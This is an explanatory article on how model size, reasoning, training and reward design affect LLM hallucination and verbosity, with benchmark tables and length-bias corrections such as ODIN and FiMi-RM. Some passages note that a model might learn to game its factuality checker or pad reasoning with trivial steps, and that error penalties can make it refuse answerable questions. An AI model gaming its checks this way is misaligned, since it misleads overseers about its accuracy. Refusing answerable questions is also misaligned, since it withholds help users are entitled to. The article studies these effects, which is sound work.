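*HalluWorld* (2026) varied how much models reasoned about a simulated grid world, where a program can check every claim. GPT-5.5's hallucination rate stayed between 4.8% and 5.0% at every setting, including with reasoning off. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate was 7.2% with reasoning off and 7.7% to 8.1% with it on. Most of that increase came from questions about causes, where the rate rose from 19.7% to between 24.0% and 27.1%.

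Neither test compares checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. Switching off a model's reasoning doesn't undo its training, so a tendency to guess could appear with reasoning on or off. An evaluator who finds the same error rate in both settings therefore can't rule out reinforcement learning as the cause.

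## Whether larger and newer models are wordier and less accurate

Larger models usually answer more factual questions correctly than smaller ones from the same family, and in most recent tests a smaller share of their claims is false. But they aren't reliably better at abstaining instead of guessing. Newer models are harder to judge as a group, because an update can change a model's size, training and access to web search at once.

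### Where the belief comes from

In *TruthfulQA* (2021), Lin, Hilton and Evans asked models questions that many people get wrong because of a common misconception. Larger models repeated more of these falsehoods than smaller ones. This fits how pretraining works, since a model that predicts human text better will also predict popular mistakes better. But misconceptions are an unusual test of knowledge, because the false version may be more common in the training text than the true one. The most common version of a date of birth or a chemical formula is usually right, so better prediction should help with those.

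Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that larger models, and models with more training to follow instructions, avoided fewer questions and gave more wrong answers. Attempting more questions can add right answers as well as wrong ones, so the increase in wrong answers doesn't mean these models could answer fewer questions correctly.

In the same year, Wei and colleagues, who developed SAFE, found that larger models were more factual in long answers. They scored answers with F1@K, which favours longer outputs, so the larger models may have scored higher partly because they wrote more.

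### HalluHard: long answers with citations

Older tests had become so easy that they no longer separated the best models. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) notes that the GPT-5 family's hallucination rate on LongFact had fallen to around 1%. The HalluHard benchmark has 950 opening questions, 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Half of the research questions concern papers with only 5 to 30 citations. Another model writes a follow-up question after each of the first two answers, and the conversation ends after the third. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources.

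An LLM judge takes up to five claims from each answer, searches the web for the cited sources and reads the full text, including PDFs. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist as described or doesn't support the claim, so a true statement with the wrong citation fails. For programming, the judge reads the whole answer and fails it if the code installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist.

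The table shows hallucination rates in percent, without web search.

| Subject | GPT-5 nano | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 77.3 | 63.5 | 52.8 | 46.4 | 67.1 | 51.8 | 44.8 |
| Research papers | 96.9 | 92.6 | 91.1 | 79.4 | 92.9 | 87.3 | 84.0 |
| Medical guidelines | 95.3 | 92.7 | 92.8 | 72.7 | 95.7 | 86.1 | 85.6 |
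| Programming | 71.0 | 54.7 | 50.3 | 36.8 | 62.5 | 37.2 | 25.7 |
| Average | 85.1 | 75.9 | 71.8 | 58.8 | 79.5 | 65.6 | 60.0 |

In both families, the average rate fell with each step up in size, or more precisely in product tier, since OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish parameter counts. The drop varied by subject. From GPT-5 nano to GPT-5, it was 24.5 points on legal cases but only 2.5 on medical guidelines, where GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 had the same rate. GPT-5.2's rate on guidelines was 20 points lower than GPT-5's, so the newer version helped far more there than a larger model of the same generation.

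These rates are much higher than users would see on everyday questions, and they include some judging errors. On about 120 claims from ten research answers, the judge agreed with two human annotators 97.0% of the time about whether the source existed and 87.9% of the time about whether it supported the claim. SAFE, which uses only search snippets, agreed with them 81.8% of the time about support.

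Web search made as much difference as size. It lowered the average rate from 60.0% to 30.2% for Opus 4.5, and from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning on. It mostly stopped the models from inventing sources. On research questions, GPT-5.2's rate of bad references fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the cited source still did not support 51.6% of the model's claims.

Hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on in the three subjects that required citations. Fan and colleagues think the models were building on their own earlier mistakes, since 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in first answers reappeared later. The rate fell in programming, probably because the follow-up questions were narrower.

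### More reasoning, more detail

Fan and colleagues also varied how much two models reasoned before answering the legal questions. The last column is the rate multiplied by the number of claims.

| Model and reasoning effort | Hallucination rate | Different sources cited | Claims | Hallucinated claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, none | 46.4% | 647 | 1,267 | 588 |
| GPT-5.2, low | 28.8% | 798 | 1,449 | 417 |
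| GPT-5.2, medium | 33.5% | 882 | 1,472 | 493 |
| GPT-5.2, high | 25.7% | 920 | 1,477 | 380 |
| Opus 4.5, low | 46.2% | 734 | 1,184 | 547 |
| Opus 4.5, medium | 44.7% | 895 | 1,389 | 621 |
| Opus 4.5, high | 44.8% | 1,073 | 1,454 | 651 |

They conclude that stronger reasoning tends to produce longer and more detailed answers, which creates more chances to hallucinate. The table is good evidence of more detail, but neither count measures length. The judge took at most five claims per answer, which capped the total at 1,500, so a rise towards that limit mainly means that more answers contained at least five claims.

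Both models gave more detail at high effort than at low, but only Opus 4.5 made more hallucinated claims. Its hallucination rate hardly changed, so the sample contained 19% more hallucinated claims at high effort. GPT-5.2 cited 42% more sources, but its rate fell enough that it made fewer hallucinated claims in total. That rate was higher at medium effort than at low, so more reasoning didn't consistently lower it.

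Turning reasoning on did not consistently help across developers either. It lowered GPT-5's average rate from 71.8% to 64.8%, but DeepSeek-V3.2's was 75.8% without reasoning and 76.8% with it.

### Knowing more and guessing less

HalluHard counts only the claims a model makes, so it doesn't measure how often a model abstains. AA-Omniscience counts right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, and it ranks the Claude models in a different order. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the worst of the three Claude models on HalluHard, but it had the lowest hallucination rate of any model on AA-Omniscience when Jackson and colleagues launched that benchmark in November 2025. Its rate was under 30%, compared with 48% for the larger Sonnet 4.5.

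Both results can be right. Haiku often abstained on short questions when it was allowed to. When it had to write a long answer with citations, it had less knowledge to draw on than Sonnet and made more unsupported claims. Someone choosing a model for short lookups could therefore reasonably rank the two differently from someone choosing one for research reports.

Larger open models also had higher accuracy on AA-Omniscience, but not always a better overall score. Llama 3.1 405B scored higher overall than versions of Kimi K2, a larger model, because it guessed less. MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, on a later leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, which runs the benchmark. A model that small can't answer many of the questions correctly, so it must have declined nearly all of them.

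Artificial Analysis' current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, dates from October 2026. It has 3,000 questions, half as many as the original, because the company removed those that had become too easy. Most models' scores fell as a result, so comparing an old model's score on the original with a new model's score on v1.1 could make the new model look worse than it is.

Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, with 68% of the questions right. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 46, so it answered about 22% wrongly. That is roughly two-thirds of the questions it didn't get right, a share known as the hallucination rate. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, so it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but its net score isn't among the top three, so it must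 have got fewer than half the questions right.

When a task doesn't depend on stored facts, size and release date may matter even less. *HalluWorld* tested models on a set of especially hard questions about a simulated grid world. OpenAI's older o3 had a hallucination rate of 15.5% and GPT-5.5 had 17.1%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 had nearly equal rates of 17.8% and 17.9%. *HalluWorld* selected these questions partly because at least five models did badly on them, which would tend to shrink the differences between models.

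### What changes from one version to the next

A more accurate model can still guess often. In late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was 14 points more accurate on AA-Omniscience than the previous leader, Grok 4, but still had a hallucination rate of 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was about as accurate but declined to answer far more often instead of giving a wrong answer. On the leaderboard that Artificial Analysis published after Gemini 3.1 Pro's release, Gemini 3 Pro had 56% accuracy and a net score of 16, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 55% and 33. Subtracting the net score from the accuracy gives about 40 wrong answers per 100 questions for Gemini 3 Pro and 22 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

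The improvement didn't carry over to every task. *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that in The Decoder's own fact-checking test, Gemini 3.1 Pro verified only about a quarter of the statements in initial runs, fewer than Gemini 3 Pro.

OpenAI has claimed a similar improvement for ChatGPT's default model. According to its *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), the new model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in areas such as medicine, law and finance. It also made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. Both figures come from internal evaluations, so outsiders can't check the prompts or the grading.

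OpenAI also says that GPT-5.5 Instant's answers are less verbose, so part of the first reduction may come from making fewer claims. The model's error rate per claim fell by about 32% if it made 30% fewer claims than its predecessor, but didn't fall at all if it made 52.5% fewer. Counting the claims in each model's answers would show how much of the reduction came from making fewer claims.

The second figure comes from conversations that users flagged because an earlier answer seemed wrong. If the comparison counts the errors in those flagged answers, any second attempt would probably look better, even one by the same model. Generating new answers from both models on the flagged prompts would reduce this problem.

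An example in OpenAI's announcement shows that GPT-5.5 Instant can still work through a problem in its visible answer. A user asks whether a solution to √(x + 7) = x − 1 looks right. Both models first approve it, then find that x = 3 doesn't satisfy the equation. GPT-5.3 Instant wrongly concludes that there is no real solution. GPT-5.5 Instant finds the user's algebra mistake and gives the correct answer, (3 + √33)/2. The newer model is more accurate here, but a user who read only its first line would think the solution was correct.

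YapBench found only a weak tendency for newer models to write more than they needed to, with large differences between developers.

### How quickly findings go out of date

Faults that researchers document in one generation of models often fade in the next. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, describes a preprint of the same name that Owen Queen and James Zou of Stanford University posted on 2 November 2026. Queen and Zou retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models, both small open ones and large commercial ones. Within 15 months of publication, most of the findings no longer held or had become much weaker. The best current models, for instance, fabricated no citations or almost none.

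The preprint has not been peer reviewed. Widely cited findings may also go out of date sooner than others, because developers know about them and can train models to avoid the faults they describe.

Even the older models GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 seldom invented a reference in HalluHard when they could search the web. They more often cited a real paper for something it didn't support. A test for fabricated references would miss that error, so the result on citations doesn't mean that the best models now cite sources correctly.

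Many measurements of length and accuracy come from models that are now old. Zhao and colleagues, for example, measured how precision falls as length increases on GPT-4o. Turner criticises a study from April 2026 that tested only GPT-4o but drew conclusions about generative AI as a whole. An evaluator can reuse an older study's method, but should repeat the measurement on the model being evaluated before acting on the old result.

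### Separating size, release date and training

To isolate the effect of size, an evaluator needs models with different numbers of parameters but the same training data and later training. Open model families such as Qwen3 come closest. Chakrabarti found that larger Qwen3 models made fewer unsupported claims, but developers may train the small models in a family differently from the large ones.

Training can change a model's accuracy even when its size stays the same. When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on human answers, the biographies it wrote contained roughly twice as many wrong claims. A release date has no effect of its own and only indicates that something else has probably changed.

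A developer who has both a small and a large base model can separate size from training by applying the old and the new training method to each. Suppose this gives the following levels of factual precision (the numbers are invented):

| | Old training | New training |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 80% | 77% |
| Large model | 88% | 90% |

If the developer replaces the large model trained the old way with a cheaper small model trained the new way, users see precision fall from 88% to 77%. Most of that drop comes from the change in size, though users might well blame the new training. Moving to the small model lowers precision by 8 points under the old training and 13 under the new, an average of 10.5, so the new training accounts for only 0.5 points of the drop.

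That average doesn't show that the new training made the large model better and the small one worse. This could happen if the new example answers contain facts that only the large model had already learned, the problem that Gekhman and colleagues studied. The small model would then need different examples.

The developer should fill in the same table for answer length, number of claims and number of abstentions. If the new training lengthens both models' answers by a similar amount, it is the likely cause of the verbosity. If only the large model writes more, the extra text may be facts that the small model doesn't know, and someone has to read the answers to decide whether the questions called for those facts.

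## Choosing a correction and checking what it costs

The right correction depends on the cause. R-DPO and SimPO limit the length that DPO adds, Dr. GRPO removes the smaller penalty that long wrong responses get, and FLAME avoids fine-tuning examples that contain facts the model doesn't know. A reward model that favours length needs a different correction, as does a reward that ignores accuracy or encourages guessing. Each correction can also remove something useful, so the developer has to measure the loss along with the gain.

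### Removing length from a reward model

Early corrections changed the comparisons used to train the reward model. Singhal and colleagues tried balancing the data by length, dropping easy examples, and adding pairs in which the worse answer came from an unrelated prompt. Few of these changes weakened the link between reward and length while keeping the reward model accurate.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, changed the reward model itself. ODIN has two output heads, small sets of weights that each turn the model's internal representation of an answer into a score. During training, the sum of the two scores predicts which answer raters preferred. An extra loss makes one head follow the answer's length and the other ignore it:

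length loss = |correlation of quality score with length| − correlation of length score with length

The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the length score tracks length perfectly and the quality score is uncorrelated with it. Another loss pushes the two heads' weights towards being perpendicular, so that the heads rely on different features. The developer then discards the length head and uses only the quality score in reinforcement learning.

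On a set of human-rated conversations, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.45 to −0.03, while accuracy at predicting the raters' choices fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Accuracy fell from 86.8% to 82.4% where raters had preferred the longer answer, and rose from 39.3% to 45.4%, still worse than chance, where they had preferred the shorter one. A correlation near zero doesn't rule out a preference for the longer of two answers to the same question, because it is calculated across answers to different questions.

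To compare methods fairly, Chen and colleagues trained many models with different settings and plotted each one's average length against its score in GPT-4's comparisons with the starting model. They then drew a line through each method's best score at every length. If one method's line is higher at the same length, longer answers alone can't explain its advantage. From 210 tokens upwards, ODIN's line was above those of ordinary reward models, even when these included a penalty for every token. Eight students compared answers at three matched lengths and preferred ODIN's at all three, though their guidelines asked them to consider brevity. The study did not check the individual claims in long answers.

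ODIN's loss measures only a linear relation between reward and length. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) found that the reward rose steadily with length up to about 100 tokens and more slowly up to 200, then showed no clear pattern. Their method, FiMi-RM, first trains an ordinary reward model and then a small network that predicts the reward from length alone. It then retrains the reward model to score the preferred answer higher while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the network's predictions. Training alternates between the two models, so the network can adjust as the bias changes.

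With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, FiMi-RM gained 8.7 points of accuracy where raters preferred the shorter answer and lost 8.8 points where they preferred the longer one. Overall accuracy fell from 70.8% to 69.0%. When the reward model picked the best of eight answers, the length-controlled win rate rose from 70.3% to 72.8%, and the average answer shrank from 170 tokens to 146.

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, add two kinds of answer pairs to the training data. The first kind has similar content but different lengths, and the second has similar lengths but different content. For the question about Einstein's birthday, the first might give the same date in 10 words and in 60, and the second might give a right and a wrong date in 10 words each. They report less length bias in the rewards and more concise answers from the tuned model.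 Someone should check a sample of these pairs by hand, because rewriting an answer to change its length can also change its content.

### Correcting the scores after training

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, leave the reward model alone and adjust its scores. If r is an answer's score and m is the average score of answers of about the same length, the corrected difference between answers A and B is:

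(r_A − r_B) − (m_A − m_B)

Suppose a long answer scores 2.0 and a short one scores 1.2, a difference of 0.8. If long answers average 1.5 and short ones 0.5, the difference expected from length is 1.0. Subtracting that from 0.8 gives a corrected difference of −0.2, so the short answer ranks higher.

The best version estimates m by fitting a line through answers of similar length, giving the most weight to those closest in length. Correcting 300,000 scores takes about 30 seconds on one processor. The correction raised accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 3.11 points across 33 reward models, with individual changes ranging from a loss of about one point to a gain of about nine.

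Huang and colleagues then used the corrected scores to choose preference pairs for DPO. The next table compares the corrected scores with the original ones and with a simple penalty of 0.001 points per character. The reward model is the same throughout, and "benchmarks" is the average score on eight standard tests.

| Scores used for DPO | Llama 3 8B: controlled win rate | Llama: characters | Llama: benchmarks | Gemma 2 9B: controlled win rate | Gemma: characters | Gemma: benchmarks |
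|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 23.9% | 1,967 | 62.7 | 47.0% | 1,521 | 63.7 |
| Original | 41.0% | 2,438 | 60.9 | 63.2% | 2,106 | 55.3 |
| Length penalty | 48.4% | 1,996 | 62.1 | 66.3% | 1,426 | 57.3 |
| Corrected | 50.5% | 1,858 | 61.8 | 70.5% | 1,780 | 58.3 |

The simple penalty achieved about three-quarters of the improvement for Llama but less than half for Gemma. It is easy enough to try first, although the right penalty size depends on the reward model's scale. Even with corrected scores, Gemma lost more than five points on the benchmarks, so correcting for length did not undo all the damage from DPO. The length-controlled win rate may also overstate the gains from these methods because it gives less credit for length. Developers should check the result with human comparisons at matched lengths.

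This correction assumes that longer answers are no better on average. If they are better, subtracting m removes credit they deserve. Huang and colleagues therefore let the developer subtract only part of m.

### When a question needs a longer answer

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a preference for length can be genuine, since users sometimes ask for detail. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) argues that existing corrections reduce accuracy because they treat every question alike. A request to explain something as if to a five-year-old may need a long answer, while a question about what makes garlic spicy usually doesn't.

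Their method, ALBM, keeps both of ODIN's heads and adds a third that reads only the prompt and decides how much length should count:

reward = quality score + w(prompt) × length score

They compared it with an ordinary reward model and two earlier repairs on the WebGPT comparisons.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Errors when raters preferred the longer answer | Errors when raters preferred the shorter answer |
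|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Length-balanced data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% |

ODIN lowered accuracy by 4.3 points here, compared with 0.9 in its own test, so a developer can't assume that the loss will be the same on new data. After reinforcement learning, answers were 32% longer than the starting model's with the ordinary reward model, 15% longer with ALBM, 4% longer with ODIN and 37% shorter with balanced data. GPT-4o preferred the ordinary model's answers to the balanced-data model's by 45% to 25%. ALBM's answers beat the ordinary model's by 37% to 28%.

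This is good evidence that removing all credit for length can overcorrect, but weaker evidence that ALBM can identify which questions need long answers. Bu and colleagues call a question "length-sensitive" whenever raters chose the longer answer, but the raters may have chosen it because they favour length or because it was correct. With two other base models, ALBM was also slightly less accurate than the ordinary reward model (63.3% against 64.5%, and 62.9% against 63.3%). A better test would be to ask people how much detail each question needs before showing them any answers.

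### Rewarding accurate claims

Removing a length bias doesn't make the remaining claims true. One remedy is to rank a model's own answers by factual precision and train it on the resulting pairs with DPO. According to *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Tian and colleagues did this in 2023 with prompts from specific domains.

The more precise answer in a pair is often the shorter one because it leaves out doubtful claims, so DPO can teach the model to write less. To prevent this, *Learning to Reason for Factuality* used only pairs whose lengths differed by no more than 10%. After supervised fine-tuning and DPO, Llama 3.1 8B's precision rose from 45.0% to 67.8%, and the number of supported claims per answer rose slightly. But GPT-4o chose the new answers over the original model's only 37.8% of the time.

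The same study then trained the model with GRPO on a reward with three parts, for precision, detail and relevance:

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × W

F is the number of supported claims, and T is the total number of claims. W is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer over the original model's and 0 otherwise. λ and μ are weights.

A reward based on precision alone, F / T, would give 1.0 to an answer with a single true claim and 0.9 to one with 45 true claims out of 50. The extra 1 in the denominator lowers the single-claim answer's score to 0.5 and gives an empty answer 0. But an answer with ten claims, all true, still scores 0.91, more than the 0.88 for 45 out of 50. Adding the detail term with λ at 0.1 reverses that order by raising the ten-claim answer to 1.15 and the 50-claim answer to 1.27.

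The table shows averages over six tests of long answers.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
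| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

According to the paper, a precision-only reward leads to much shorter answers, but in this run the model made more supported claims than before. The extra 1 in the denominator may have discouraged very short answers. However, some of the added facts were irrelevant. When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" in an early experiment, the model called him an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

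The reward for precision and detail produced the highest precision but the lowest win rate, so a developer who measured only claims would have chosen the least helpful model. The paper's main version rewards precision and relevance, but not detail. The model trained this way made 11.3 fewer unsupported claims per answer than the original model. Based on the midpoint calculation, about nine of these came from a lower error rate and two from making fewer claims.

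The training reward and the final test both use VeriScore, although with different models doing the checking, and no human verified the results. The model may therefore have learned to write claims that VeriScore tends to accept. Testing it with another checker and having people look up a sample of its claims would help rule this out.

Other rewards add different safeguards. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a checklist of facts prepared before training with a general preference reward and a penalty for excessive length. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* adds the average factuality of the reasoning steps to the reward for a correct final answer. A model could raise that average by adding obvious steps, much as it can raise precision by padding an answer with trivial claims.

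### Rewarding abstention

A developer can discourage guessing by subtracting points for errors. In a group of one right answer, three wrong ones and four abstentions, GRPO favours guessing if errors aren't penalised. Subtracting one point per error changes the advantage to 1.89 for the right answer, −1.13 for each wrong one and 0.38 for each abstention. The advantages then sum to −1.5 for the guesses and +1.5 for the abstentions, so training favours abstaining.

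A large penalty for errors can teach the model to refuse questions it could usually answer. If each error loses three points, answering scores better than abstaining only if the model is right more than three-quarters of the time. That threshold may be sensible for questions about drug doses, but not for film trivia.

GRPO may also fail to correct excessive abstention. Once the model abstains on every attempt at a question, all the advantages are zero, so nothing encourages it to try again, even if it could now answer correctly.

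Gekhman and colleagues' "I don't know" experiment removed about five wrong answers for every right one lost. That trade is worthwhile if avoiding a wrong answer is worth more than a fifth as much as giving a right one. The experiment trained the model on example answers rather than with a reward, so reinforcement learning could produce a different ratio. A developer can measure the loss of right answers by counting the questions that the earlier checkpoint answered reliably but the new one declines.

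### Asking for shorter answers

Someone who can't retrain a model can still tell it to be brief, but this can make the model more likely to accept a false premise.

*Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the AI testing company Giskard, tested 17 models with questions based on satirical or misleading texts in English, French and Spanish. One question was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the party Rassemblement National won the elections. No country had such a plan, but one answer described a secret agreement with Italy. The models received either a neutral system prompt or one requesting a concise answer, with several wordings of each, and three LLM judges voted on every response.

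Conciseness instructions significantly weakened resistance to misinformation in 11 of the 17 models, by up to 20%, and the other six showed no significant change. None of the 17 was a reasoning model, and all are now old. Giskard (2025) later found that the newest flagship models were not significantly better on factuality than their predecessors from 18 months earlier. That finding is a good reason to repeat the test on current models, though it doesn't show that brevity instructions still have the same effect.

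Differences in the prompts could explain why this result seems to conflict with the finding that GPT-4o's shorter biographies were more precise. The biography prompts named real people, so a short answer could keep to well-known facts. When a question rests on an invented event, even the shortest direct answer is false, and the model has to reject the premise to be accurate. The shortest biographies were also about 100 words, which leaves enough room for a correction, while some of Le Jeune and colleagues' prompts asked for only a few words.

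*Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025) suggests that effective rebuttals need more space. That is plausible, but a rebuttal can be as short as "no such plan exists." A request for brevity may also encourage the model to supply whatever the question asks for, such as the name of a country. Phare did not test these explanations separately.

An evaluator can compare three instructions: a neutral one, "answer briefly", and "answer briefly, but first correct any false assumption in the question". The evaluator should test each one on both sound questions and questions with a false premise. If the third instruction keeps answers short and restores the model's resistance to false premises, it is the better choice. If it doesn't, the operator can limit the brevity instruction to simple lookups.

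### Causes, corrections and signs of failure

| Cause | Correction | Measure to watch | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model favours length | Separate length head, counterfactual pairs or corrected scores | Accuracy where the longer answer is better and where the shorter one is | Answers omit necessary steps or warnings |
| DPO adds up small gains over every token | R-DPO or SimPO | Answer length, and win rate at matched lengths | Answers keep growing, or get shorter and worse |
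| GRPO divides by response length | Dr. GRPO | Lengths of right and wrong responses, counted separately | Wrong responses keep growing after the reward levels off |
| Fine-tuning examples contain unfamiliar facts | FLAME or early stopping | Accuracy on facts the base model knew | Known facts are still lost, or the model follows instructions less well |
| Reward ignores factual accuracy | Reward for precision and relevance | Precision, supported claims and win rate together | Short, empty or off-topic answers with high precision |
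| Scoring encourages guessing | Penalty for errors, with abstention scoring zero | Right answers, wrong answers and abstentions | The model declines questions it used to answer correctly |
| Default style is too wordy | Instruction to be brief and correct false assumptions | Length, and accuracy on questions with false premises | Short answers that accept a false premise |
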